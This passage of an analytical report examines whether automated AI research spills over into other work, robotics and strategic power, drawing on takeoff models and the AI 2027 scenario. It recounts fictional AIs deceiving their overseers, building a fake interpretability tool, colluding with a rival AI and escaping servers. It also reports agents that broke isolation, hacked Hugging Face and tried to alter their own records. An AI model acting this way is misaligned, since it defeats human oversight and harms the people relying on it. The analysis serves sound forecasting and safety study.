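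The gap between 82 per cent and acceptable work may be small. Hong and colleagues had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it well enough on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. But the requirements a model misses may be much harder than those it meets, so the percentage doesn't show how much improvement is still needed. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, reaches a similar conclusion after using the model. He finds it almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but well behind people in parts of many of those tasks.

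### The same models at mathematics

GPT-6 Astra misread its own pilot experiment, but OpenAI reports that the same model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI has also used AI to prove that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, when OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

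Developers can train a model on millions of attempted proofs because a proof checker can mark them, but nobody has a similar tool for judging whether an article picked out the right finding. METR reports that even in software, agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do.

The larger gap seems to be between the parts of a job that a computer can check and the parts it can't, rather than between AI research and other professions. Planning research projects at Epoch AI is much closer to AI research than nursing is, yet models fall short there in much the same way as Mollick found elsewhere. AI research has plenty of both kinds of work. If research taste is something a computer can't check, an AI company will have to find a way to train judgement before it can fully automate its own research, and that method may work for other professions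 too. Many skills would then transfer, but AI research would not be automated much earlier than other work. If automated researchers can instead rely on fast experiments and clear scores, research could be automated much earlier, while models still lack the judgement that other jobs need.

### From a lag to a gap in effective compute

A takeoff model can turn a lag into a gap in effective compute by multiplying the lag by the growth rate of effective compute. In an invented example, a skill trails AI research by 18 months and effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the skill needs 1.5 factors of ten more effective compute, or about 30 times as much. If AI then takes over research and makes it ten times faster, how long the skill takes to catch up depends on what that speeds up.

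| What the skill is waiting for | Growth of effective compute after automation | Remaining lag |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, with all progress ten times faster | 10 factors of ten a year | 1.8 months |
| Effective compute, with only the software half of progress faster | 5.5 factors of ten a year | 3.3 months |
| Data that someone has to gather in the world | makes no difference | 18 months |

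In the middle row, software and hardware each contributed half an order of magnitude a year. Software now contributes five orders of magnitude a year, while hardware still contributes half an order of magnitude.

The cause of a lag can matter more than its length. In the middle row, a skill that is five years behind because it lacks effective compute would catch up in 11 months, well before one that is 18 months behind for lack of data. In those 18 months, AI research would make as much progress as it would have made in 15 years at the old pace.

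If the lag has both causes, with six of the 18 months spent gathering data and the other 12 waiting for effective compute, the total in the middle row falls only to about eight months, and gathering data takes up six of those months. Companies could shorten this by gathering the data beforehand, provided they knew what they would need.

The same conversion turns the two-year lag in computer use that METR measured into a gap in effective compute. The gap is about 144-fold if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, as in the later update of Davidson's model, but only about sixfold at the 2.5-fold rate Davidson first used. The 144-fold gap is close to the 200-fold increase that one jump takes with Lifland's December inputs in the AI Futures Model. The *AI 2027* supplement allowed one jump for all cognitive work outside AI research. That allowance looks about right for computer use in early 2025,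 but it is probably too small for the skill furthest behind.

Scores on paid work can also supply a slope. Between February and July 2026, the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose by 11.6 percentage points. If effective compute was growing tenfold a year, that is about 28 points for each factor of ten, compared with 20 in Davidson's central case and 15 in GATE. But it would be wrong to use 28 as the spillover parameter, because part of the rise came from better software around the models, and some may have come from new training data for design work. Progress also tends to look fast when a score first rises from near zero. The share of the rise that would continue if only AI research sped up is unknown.

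### Data that comes from doing the work

*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models the case in the bottom row of the table. In its economy, machines get better at a task only as data about that task accumulates, and doing the task produces the data. Data for building financial models differs from data for training a surgical robot. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

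Doing a task leads to its automation, because people leave records of how they do it, machines learn from those records, and at some point machines become cheaper to use than people. The machines then keep generating data.

Suppose first that data about one task is useless for any other. Whether machines eventually do every task then depends on how easily tasks substitute for each other and how quickly extra data stops helping. When output needs every task, these weak links help automation, because the economy has to keep doing the tasks with little data and so keeps producing data about them. Automation is then complete in the long run. When tasks substitute easily enough, capital flows to the tasks that machines already do well, those tasks generate even more data, and machines may never take over the rest.

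Farboodi and colleagues call an economy connected if data from any task can benefit any other through a chain of related tasks. For example, records of contract drafting might help with regulatory compliance, which might help with insurance claims, and so on to hospital billing. In their model, a connected economy is certain to reach full automation in the long run, however easily tasks substitute for each other and however little data some of them start with.

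How long automation takes to spread to other tasks depends on how tasks share data. In the case that most closely resembles AI research, a core of tasks shares data strongly within itself and only weakly with a large periphery. Machines take over the core quickly. They take over the periphery later if little data reaches it, but also if sharing within the core is stronger, because that makes the core more productive and gives firms less reason to put capital elsewhere. A core of software, mathematics and machine learning, whose data improves all three, could therefore delay the automation of other work even if some of its data was useful there.

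Automation always slows down near the end. With a fixed stock of capital, the share of tasks left to people eventually falls as a power of time. As an illustration, if the share is inversely proportional to the square root of time and is 10 per cent after ten years, it will be 5 per cent after 40 years and 1 per cent after 1,000. If machines instead took over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, the share would fall from 10 per cent to 1 in the same time it took to fall from 100 to 10. When the exponent is small and people still do most tasks, the automated share rises by roughly the same number of percentage points with each doubling of elapsed time, so it looks nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of time.

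Machines could do many of these last tasks, but too inefficiently to be worth the computing power. Kan and colleagues already see something like this in the many tasks that aren't worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2.

Growth can still be fast despite the slow ending. When Farboodi and colleagues let capital accumulate in their model, growth explodes in finite time, even if extra data helps less and less and tasks are hard to substitute for one another. This happens because more machines do more work and produce more data, which never wears out. The power law therefore applies to learning with a fixed amount of equipment, but the stock of AI chips isn't expected to stay fixed.

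Another reason the model has limited relevance to automated AI research is that it has no AI researchers, so nobody invents ways to learn from less data or sets out to collect missing data. Firms in the model also ignore the benefit that their data brings to others. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, a planner who cared about the whole economy would at first put more capital than firms do into the tasks with little data. An AI company that pays lawyers to write and mark examples is already doing a little of this for its own benefit. The model shows what happens when learning comes only from ordinary business activity, whereas those who expect a fast takeoff think automated researchers would also pursue it deliberately.

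### Learning from less data

The clearest reason to think a data lag could close quickly is that people learn from far less data. Companies train language models on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 30 years at 250 words a minute would read about 1.3 billion words, roughly 10,000 times fewer. Lawyers qualify after reading a small fraction of that. The comparison is rough because people have eyes, teachers and an evolutionary history that a new model lacks. But a method that closed even part of this gap would help with nearly every profession at once.

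Automated researchers would be well placed to look for a method that learns from less data. They could take a field with good records, hide 99 per cent of them, and test how well a new method learned from the rest. AI has recently done best on problems like this, where a computer can score the result. If they found such a method, a skill that lagged because examples were scarce would move out of the bottom row of the table. A method that needed a tenth as much data would cut the invented 18 months to less than two, assuming that the data came in at a steady rate.

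Kokotajlo accepts that current AI has this limitation. In December 2025 he named data efficiency and continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job, as the two most plausible shortcomings of present methods. He thought human-level versions of both might be only a few years away but was unsure how much progress there had been. But he doubted that AI would need either one to automate most AI research, since larger versions of existing systems, trained on longer and more varied tasks, might be enough. The automated researchers would then find the missing methods soon.

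These methods would have to exist and the AI would have to be able to find them, as with the general learning method that Cunningham and colleagues imagine an AI discovering. The records would also have to contain the information needed for the work. If a model is trained by hiding most of a law firm's documents and learning from the rest, it can't learn what partners tell clients on the phone and never write down.

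Continual learning would help with some of that. If 10,000 copies of an AI each worked for a day as an assistant in a different office and pooled what they learned, they would have about 40 years of working experience. But many of the copies would learn the same things, and employers would have to let the AI in before it was fully competent. Tesla has been able to learn from customers' cars for years, yet its self-driving was still the slowest to improve of the skills METR compared. This suggests that pooled experience doesn't guarantee fast progress, but office assistants wouldn't necessarily improve as slowly, because driving needs much higher reliability than most office work.

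The AI Futures Model assumes that data keeps pace with algorithms, which would place every skill in the upper two rows of the invented example. The forecasters admit that in practice data could hold progress back more or less than the model assumes.

### Building a place to practise for each job

If no general method turns up, automated researchers could build a training environment for each profession, one at a time. Companies have begun to do this by hand. Farboodi and colleagues describe simulated workplaces with an email inbox, a chat program, coding tools and a browser, where a model can practise an entire office job. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to training on everything this way, but if each skill has to be trained separately, companies would have to pay for every point of improvement on every benchmark.

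Building training environments for every occupation need not be slow. A thousand teams of AI agents could work on a thousand occupations at the same time, so the total time would depend only on the hardest one. The cost doesn't look prohibitive either. GDPval's 1,320 tasks took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars to create, which is far less than AI companies spend on chips. Even if good training took a thousand times as many tasks, better tools would lower the cost of each.

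Scoring a trainee model's practice work is harder than building the simulated office it practises in. An AI can write a plausible client email and a folder of contracts for the trainee to read, but someone with experience has to judge whether the trainee's advice was good. Models can mark each other's work, but Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A model trained on such a marker's scores would learn its faults. Automated researchers might fix this by training markers on a modest number of expert judgements, and the number needed again depends on data efficiency.

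Some judgements also take time to prove right or wrong. A lawyer may learn only years later, in court, that a clause was badly drafted, and a manager may need a year to find out whether a new hire was a mistake. Old records can supply many such outcomes, and an AI that learns well from them would not have to wait for new ones. But there are no records for a kind of decision nobody has made before. Better learning methods reduce the number of outcomes a model needs, but they don't make those outcomes arrive sooner, just as a trial that follows patients for five years still takes five years if it enrols only ten people.

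## Robots, factories and physical work

An AI that could do every office job would still need machines to lay bricks or unload a ship, and someone would have to build those machines. Modellers have left physical work out, averaged it with other work, or treated it as a separate, later phase.

Davidson's takeoff model leaves out robots. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, physical capital does half of the tasks in producing goods and services, 30 per cent of those in chip research and none in software research, and these shares stay fixed. The model counts a plumber's decisions about how to move as cognitive work, so an AI that can do all cognitive tasks in the model could already control a robot and would lack only the robot itself.

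*GATE* combines manual and cognitive tasks in a single automation curve. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction probably matters a great deal, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. They left it out partly because good data on the value of physical tasks and the productivity of robots don't exist. The network model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues includes physical work in each sector's automation share, so AI could do 5 per cent of the tasks in producing goods and services by handling invoices and schedules, without doing any physical work.

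### Three feedback loops

Researchers at Forethought treat physical automation as a separate, later phase. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the chance that each of the three feedback loops introduced at the start would keep accelerating on its own.

| Loop | What AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
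|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and other software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 13 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 factors of ten on Earth |

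Software progress accelerates if the returns to research are above 1. The central estimate is 1.2, but the range runs from 0.4 to 3.6, so acceleration is roughly as likely as not. The network model uses a much higher return of 5 for chip research, but that figure covers all inputs, including laboratories and equipment, and extra thinking alone would achieve less. Returns will also fall as chips approach physical limits.

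Chip production gets the highest estimate because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above the threshold, unless scarce materials lower it again. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill likewise argue that the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and 90 per cent when chip production is included.

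These estimates exclude regulation and conflict, and apply only once AI has taken over the whole loop. The 80 per cent figure is therefore conditional on robots that can do everything from mining to running a chip factory, and is not evidence that automated AI researchers would produce such robots.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the loops in the order shown in the table. Software comes first because AI companies can generate the training data themselves. Chip engineering comes next because the engineers work at other companies, often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice, and need physical equipment for their experiments. Chip production is the loop most likely to accelerate, but it comes last because it involves the widest range of tasks and robotics has progressed slowly. It also takes the longest to complete each cycle.

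### Whether an AI that can do office work could run a robot

Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that the gap between cognitive and physical work is narrow. An AI that can do every remote job must be able to do mechanical engineering and animation, which require spatial reasoning and an understanding of how objects move. Binder thinks the same skills would let it operate machinery. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and now perform surgery with them, so the hardware has been good enough for decades. In his view, robots have mainly lacked a cheap and competent controller.

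This works for an AI that can do all remote work, but not for one that has automated only AI research, because AI research doesn't require physical skills such as catching a falling object. The human operators also draw on a lifetime of handling objects, and data of that kind is expensive to collect.

Automated AI research could also help more directly, by improving the simulators used to train robots. A commenter on Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* blames inaccurate simulations for holding back robot training. Building a better simulator mostly takes programming and physics, so AI could contribute long before it can do everything else. If robots could then learn in simulation what they now have to learn from real objects, software would replace data as the limit on some of their skills.

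### From human hands to self-replicating factories

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe three stages of accelerating physical production. In the first, AI directs human workers. A worker might wear a phone whose camera and microphone let an AI follow the job and give advice in real time. They estimate that this stage would raise physical output about tenfold. Bringing workers closer to the level of the best workers would double output, running organisations as well as the best firms would triple it, and moving displaced office workers into manual jobs would double it again.

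The estimate is probably too high if the machines stay the same. The first and last of these gains together amount to four times as much labour. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, as in the network model, this raises output only about 2.3-fold. With the gain from better organisation included, output rises about sevenfold.

In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. A network of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, until the whole network could reproduce itself without any single robot having to copy itself. In the third stage, the machines shrink, eventually to the atomic scale, because smaller things are faster to build.

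The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar think self-replicating robots could start with a doubling time of about one year, using today's physical technology and plentiful AI labour. They reach this figure in two ways:

- US manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all their output had been new capital of the same kind, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
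- A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work, so a robot costing $100,000 would pay for itself in five months. New factories are expensive to build in a hurry, which lengthens the doubling time to between one and two years. Replacing the human cognitive labour that goes into making robots might then halve it.

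Davidson and Hadshar give less weight to the second calculation. It values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall as robots multiplied, and a robot that has earned back its price hasn't yet built another robot. Their appendix is also less definite than the headline figure, since at one point it gives the likely real-world doubling time as "on the order of a few years".

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026) uses more detailed data. It starts from US input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and adds the equipment each industry needs and how fast it wears out. From these it calculates the fastest an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output were reinvested. With allowances for poorer ores and construction delays, output doubles every 1.2 years if factories run at their emergency capacity, and every nine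 months if they never stop. If people consume some of the output, the doubling times become 2.2 and 1.2 years. The calculation assumes no new technology except the AI and robots.

Those rates apply to an economy already designed for growth, whereas the present one makes a lot of consumer goods and few machine tools. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* (2026) simulates the transition. It uses electricity output to measure the economy's size, because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to expand. In the most plausible cases, output first doubles after four to five years. With half of output reinvested and an average construction delay of six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3.

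Growth could then speed up as robots get cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on the history of other industries, that the number of robots will double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. They think doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. The comparison is generous because fruit flies find their food ready to eat, whereas factories would have to mine and refine their raw materials.

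### How long a billion robots would take

Suppose that AI can do all cognitive work and that the world has a million capable robots. A billion robots running around the clock could work as many hours as about four billion full-time workers, roughly the world's workforce. Going from a million robots to a billion takes ten doublings, since 2^10 is 1,024.

| Doubling time | Time from a million robots to a billion |
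|---|---|
| 2 months | 20 months |
| 1 year at first, halving after every three doublings | 5.4 years |
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 6 years, as in the recent past | 60 years |

Fast AI research can quickly close a wide gap in effective FLOP, but it shortens the times in this table only if it makes robots quicker to build.

Building the first million robots would also take time, adding perhaps three years before the ten doublings began. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The tightest constraint is the supply of high-precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast spin into a slower, stronger movement. Current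 production of these gears is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. These figures assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help to build robots, so they describe only the start of the process.

Physical work could start to accelerate long before there are a billion robots. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* has more than 20 million robots at work after about four years, and finds that automating manufacturing doesn't require a large number. The doubling time mainly determines how long it would take to automate the remaining work, such as repairing old houses and caring for patients.

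### What could slow the robots down

Construction delays slow growth substantially. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, the first doubling of electricity output takes about four years instead of 2.4 when there is an average wait of four to six months between paying for new capital and using it. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years.

Chip factories may be harder. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* suspects that advanced chip production would be the main bottleneck because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could make up for the long lead times, but he hasn't studied the question in detail. His method is also poorly suited to it, because input-output tables combine all of an industry's products and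 so can't show a shortage of one essential machine or of a part like the reducer.

Materials look like a less serious constraint. If the economy doubled in size, the poorest copper ore in use would contain about 0.37 per cent copper, compared with an average of 0.5 per cent today. In an economy ten times larger, it would contain about 0.15 per cent, close to the point where extraction might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining accounts for only about 1 per cent of output. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years than one.

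Energy use is far below its ultimate limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion robots as efficient as the human body. For chips, Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* multiplies a 100-fold increase in their share of the world's electricity by a 3,000-fold increase in energy from solar power on Earth. This gives the five factors of ten in the table of feedback loops.

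Governments could forbid the robots, or people could refuse to work with them. Binder accepts that regulation would slow things down, but argues that "someone would say yes" and that no ban would last, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This is a good argument that an industrial explosion would happen somewhere, but automating all physical work requires most countries to allow the robots. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but not much about how likely it was. Binder similarly says that full automation may not happen, and he regards forecasts of slow growth as implicit forecasts that it won't.

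Some experiments take a fixed time. A 10,000-hour gearbox endurance test lasts almost 14 months, however many gearboxes engineers test at once. In Binder's calculation, annual doubling needs no new technology once capable robots exist, so it doesn't depend on such experiments. But long tests could delay the first capable robots and the later improvements needed for doubling times of weeks.

Engineers could skip some of the tests by accepting robots that wear out. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, so it would be worth building even if it broke down after a year. He argues more generally in Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that cheap, disposable infrastructure suits a fast-growing economy. A short lifespan is reasonable for a warehouse robot but not for a bridge or a nuclear plant.

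### If physical automation takes decades

Slow robotics would hardly affect the forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips. Better chip designs would also help, as long as people kept making the chips. Davidson and colleagues estimate that these two feedback loops, in software and chip design, have room for 19 factors of ten of improvement in total, compared with the four in Davidson's effective FLOP gap. AI could therefore still quickly come to do all cognitive work, if software gains carry over to other professions and the loops are strong enough.

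Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, adjusts his model's forecast of five years from an automated coder to superintelligence down to about two. The shorter forecast relies largely on AI also automating chip production and the wider economy. Without robots, part of that adjustment disappears, and the forecast should move back towards five years.

The growth forecasts would change the most. GATE's date for full automation would be wrong, because its tasks include physical ones. If AI did half of all tasks, all of them cognitive, and displaced workers moved into the remaining jobs, GATE's 5.8-fold rise in effective labour would still be enough for growth of 20 per cent a year for nearly ten years, provided the supply of machines and buildings kept up. In the network model, explosive growth requires automating a few per cent of tasks outside software, and these could all be cognitive. But the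 model assumes an elasticity of 1, which is hard to believe for work such as construction, where doing more of other tasks can't easily make up for a shortage of bricklayers.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* predicts an intelligence explosion and faster scientific progress, but economic growth rates far below those that theorists of explosive growth expect.

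Physical output could grow quickly even without robots in the first stage that Davidson and Hadshar describe, because that stage needs only human workers and an AI that can direct them. If their tenfold gain took 20 years, output would grow by about 12 per cent a year, and the sevenfold gain would mean about 10 per cent. Some of those workers could build chip factories and power stations, which would give the software and chip technology feedback loops more computing power. How fast this happened would depend on regulators and on how many people were willing to be filmed throughout their working day and take instructions from an AI.

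## From broad ability to economic and strategic power

In *AI 2027*, AI directs factory workers through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses during 2028, and by the end of that year the factories make a million robots a month. By then people have already lost control of events. Their last plausible chance to keep it was probably in December 2027, before the robot factories existed. The AI gets its power from officials who consult it for hours every day. On this account, an AI could gain power over a state while people still did nearly all physical work.

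### The abilities AI 2027 credits to its AI systems

The scenario splits in October 2027. OpenBrain, the fictional AI company, has evidence that its superhuman researcher, Agent-4, is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. In the "race" ending, the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves Agent-4's interests. The table follows that ending.

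| Date | Abilities | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 (Agent-4) | Better than any human at AI research; superhuman hacking | Supplements on takeoff and security |
| October 2027 | Persuasion, help with bioweapons, most white-collar jobs | Story |
| November 2027 (Agent-5) | Far beyond the best human at AI research | Takeoff supplement |
| November 2027 | Better at office politics than any group of people | Story |
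| December 2027 | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | Takeoff supplement |
| December 2027 | Lobbying, strategic advice, predicting how events will play out | Story |
| 2028 | Weapons design, planning of factories, a million robots a month | Story, with rough comparisons for the robots' growth |
| 2029 to 2030 | Insect-sized armed drones, then engineered diseases that kill almost everyone | Story |

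The takeoff supplement gives one date for all cognitive work outside AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors didn't estimate separately when AI would become a great lobbyist or general. Both skills arrive in December 2027 because the definition of superintelligence includes them. They did rate hacking separately. In a footnote, *AI 2027* puts Agent-4 on a par with 200 top experts working for a month, and estimates that this would more likely than not let it take over some of the servers it runs on.

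In November, Agent-5 has no special training outside AI research, but it can quickly surpass top experts by studying easily available materials. According to another footnote, by mid-2028 it has only a few months of experience in most professions, so some people are briefly still better at niche skills. The scenario addresses the worry that other professions need data from practice by assuming that Agent-5 learns this fast.

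The political part of the story requires much less ability. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, and they avoid claiming that AI could talk anyone into anything. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, trades small favours and hides its aims. Some of this deception is close to AI research, such as building a fake tool for reading its own thoughts that gives correct results in every test but reports that the thoughts are harmless.

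The loss of control in *AI 2027* depends less on full spillover than on people's decisions to rely on the AIs. OpenBrain lets Agent-4 run its cybersecurity, and within weeks of Agent-5's arrival the most powerful people in Washington are relying on it. Even then, Agent-5 doesn't attempt an open coup, because people could probably still switch it off. A more cautious government could prevent the loss of control at this point without knowing how skills transfer.

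### Turning car factories into robot factories

The "slowdown" ending, in which the committee votes to rein in Agent-4, has more detail about the robots. American factories make about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that OpenBrain might make 100,000 robots a month if it bought and converted a tenth of those factories in early 2028. The scenario then projects a million robots a month by the middle of the year, counting autonomous vehicles and assembly-line machines as well as humanoids.

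If factories could build one robot in place of each car, making a million robots a month would take the capacity of the whole American car industry. Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that no industry has converted its assembly lines this fast. As a precedent, they cite the car factories that switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War, and they expect superintelligences to convert factories faster by talking to every worker and supplier at once. They also cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time, though they take it with "a massive grain of salt".

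*AI 2027*'s million robots a month is 12 million a year, while Denain and Rivière's most optimistic figure for humanoids was 10 million a year by the end of 2030, with people running the expansion. The comparison is loose because *AI 2027* also counts simpler machines. But an AI giving instructions by phone can't supply precision gears that haven't been made yet, and the scenario includes no calculation for such parts. If the conversion took five years instead of a few months, the robot economy would come later, but the political events of December 2027 would not change.

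### Aschenbrenner's military advantage

Aschenbrenner's route to power relies more on technology. In *Situational Awareness*, he compares a country with superintelligence to the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which beat Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. He puts the coalition's technological lead at perhaps 20 to 30 years. He argues that if superintelligence compresses a century of technological progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He thinks such a lead could even defeat nuclear deterrence, with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground, and much better missile defences.

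His argument depends on both the speed and the lead. If military technology advances ten times faster than usual, a lead of two to three years equals 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. But in *AI 2027* the Chinese company is only two months behind OpenBrain when Agent-4 appears, which at that speed equals 20 months. For a two-month lead to match even the lower end of the Gulf War gap, 20 years, military technology would have to advance 120 times faster than usual. AI software might advance that fast for a while, but armed forces also have to test weapons, build them and learn to use them.

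Hacking could bring strategic power without factories, and Aschenbrenner suggests that it might be enough to disable an enemy's forces. *AI 2027* is more cautious. In its slowdown ending, American cyberattacks and the precautions against them slow the Chinese AI project by about 25 per cent, and by 40 per cent once American AI has pulled ahead. Even superhuman hackers only delay the project, because its data centre is isolated and well defended. The two accounts disagree about whether an AI that is superb at hacking can disarm a major power, and neither derives its result from data.

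### Three claims behind the scenarios

Both accounts need some version of these claims:

- AI that is superhuman at research soon becomes superhuman at most other cognitive work.
- With those abilities, it can produce decisive technology or decisive influence.
- The AI, or the people who control it, can use these before rivals and institutions respond.

The claim about cognitive work is the spillover assumption, and the evidence does not settle it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 policy paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, allows that AI could become superhuman at hacking and mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Its authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

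They also doubt that general ability would be enough to produce decisive technology. Even an AI that surpassed people at everything might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need new supply chains and regulators have to approve the results. Influence doesn't depend on supply chains, but it weakens when other people have good advisers too. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee gives both parties in the presidential election equal access to its AI. It also lets all its members read each other's conversations with the AI, so that nobody can use it to plot in secret.

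The claim about timing depends on who takes power. A state that wanted to dominate its rivals would need to stay ahead of them until its weapons were ready. Rivals who saw this coming might attack first, as Chan and colleagues warn, and in *AI 2027* both sides consider doing so. But an AI acting for itself may not need a lead over other countries. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, China builds its own advanced weapons and its own superhuman AI, which then makes a secret deal with Agent-5 against the people of both countries. China responds in time to keep up with America, but this does not help keep people in control. In that case, the outcome depends on how quickly each government notices that its own AI is deceiving it.

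### Slowing the sequence down

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments act to delay it until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists the main measures as slower research, more openness from AI companies, and power spread across more companies and countries.

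In *AI 2040*, world GDP grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s despite negotiated limits on AI and robot production, according to a footnote quoted by a reader. That is about 70 per cent a year, or a doubling every 16 months. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, from 80,000 Hours, reports that only 8 per cent of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s. One of the scenario's authors explains in a discussion that people have many years to work with AI that is roughly at human level.

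*AI 2027* has an AI gain political control before it transforms the economy, while Plan A has AI transform the economy for years before anyone builds superintelligence. AI can therefore gain strategic power before economic power, or the reverse. Plan A requires AI and robots to take over nearly all ordinary work, so it relies heavily on spillover into physical jobs, but it doesn't require AI to be much better than people at any of them.

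Critics of the AI Futures Project's plan worry that the delay might not hold. One commenter argues that limits on data centres won't help if researchers keep publishing, because somebody may discover an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. Someone points out in reply that the plan also includes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter expects that both governments could hide projects from each other, which would be a problem for any agreement once superintelligence became cheap to run. Another reader finds it odd that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies.

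### Dangers that need only a few abilities

Some dangers in these scenarios come before AI research is fully automated. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, Agent-1, the AI of late 2025, is already a good hacker, because the training that teaches it to write code and browse the web also teaches it to break into computers. It could also help terrorists design biological weapons. By January 2027, Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself to other servers and evade detection. A month later, it is still slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once.

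A real incident involved the same mixture of skills. In July 2026, according to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work on security tests in isolation communicated over a makeshift message board. They got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The agents needed computing skills for this, and skill at law or medicine would not have helped them.

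Weak spillover could make some dangers worse. A virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. If AI is excellent at designing both but little use in factories and clinics, attackers gain more than defenders. Chan and colleagues expect a more even balance in cybersecurity, where both attack and defence can proceed as fast as AI can work.

People could lose oversight of AI development even if only AI research were automated. As they do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. A flawed AI could also pass its flaws on to its successors. A leader who wanted to rule without the cooperation of soldiers and civil servants would need much broader automation, because AI would have to do a large part of their work. This danger therefore grows as the state uses AI for more of its work.

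### The case that institutions set the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect institutions to keep up with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use the products well. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, and to come most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

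They also reject the idea that greater intelligence leads straight to greater power. For instance, they think trained people already forecast elections nearly as well as possible, because much of what happens is unpredictable. They doubt that AI will be much better than humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, even a broadly superhuman AI would lack some of the abilities that *AI 2027* gives to Agent-5. But the scenario doesn't require superhuman persuasion, so this objection weakens the later parts of the story more than it weakens the account of losing control in 2027.

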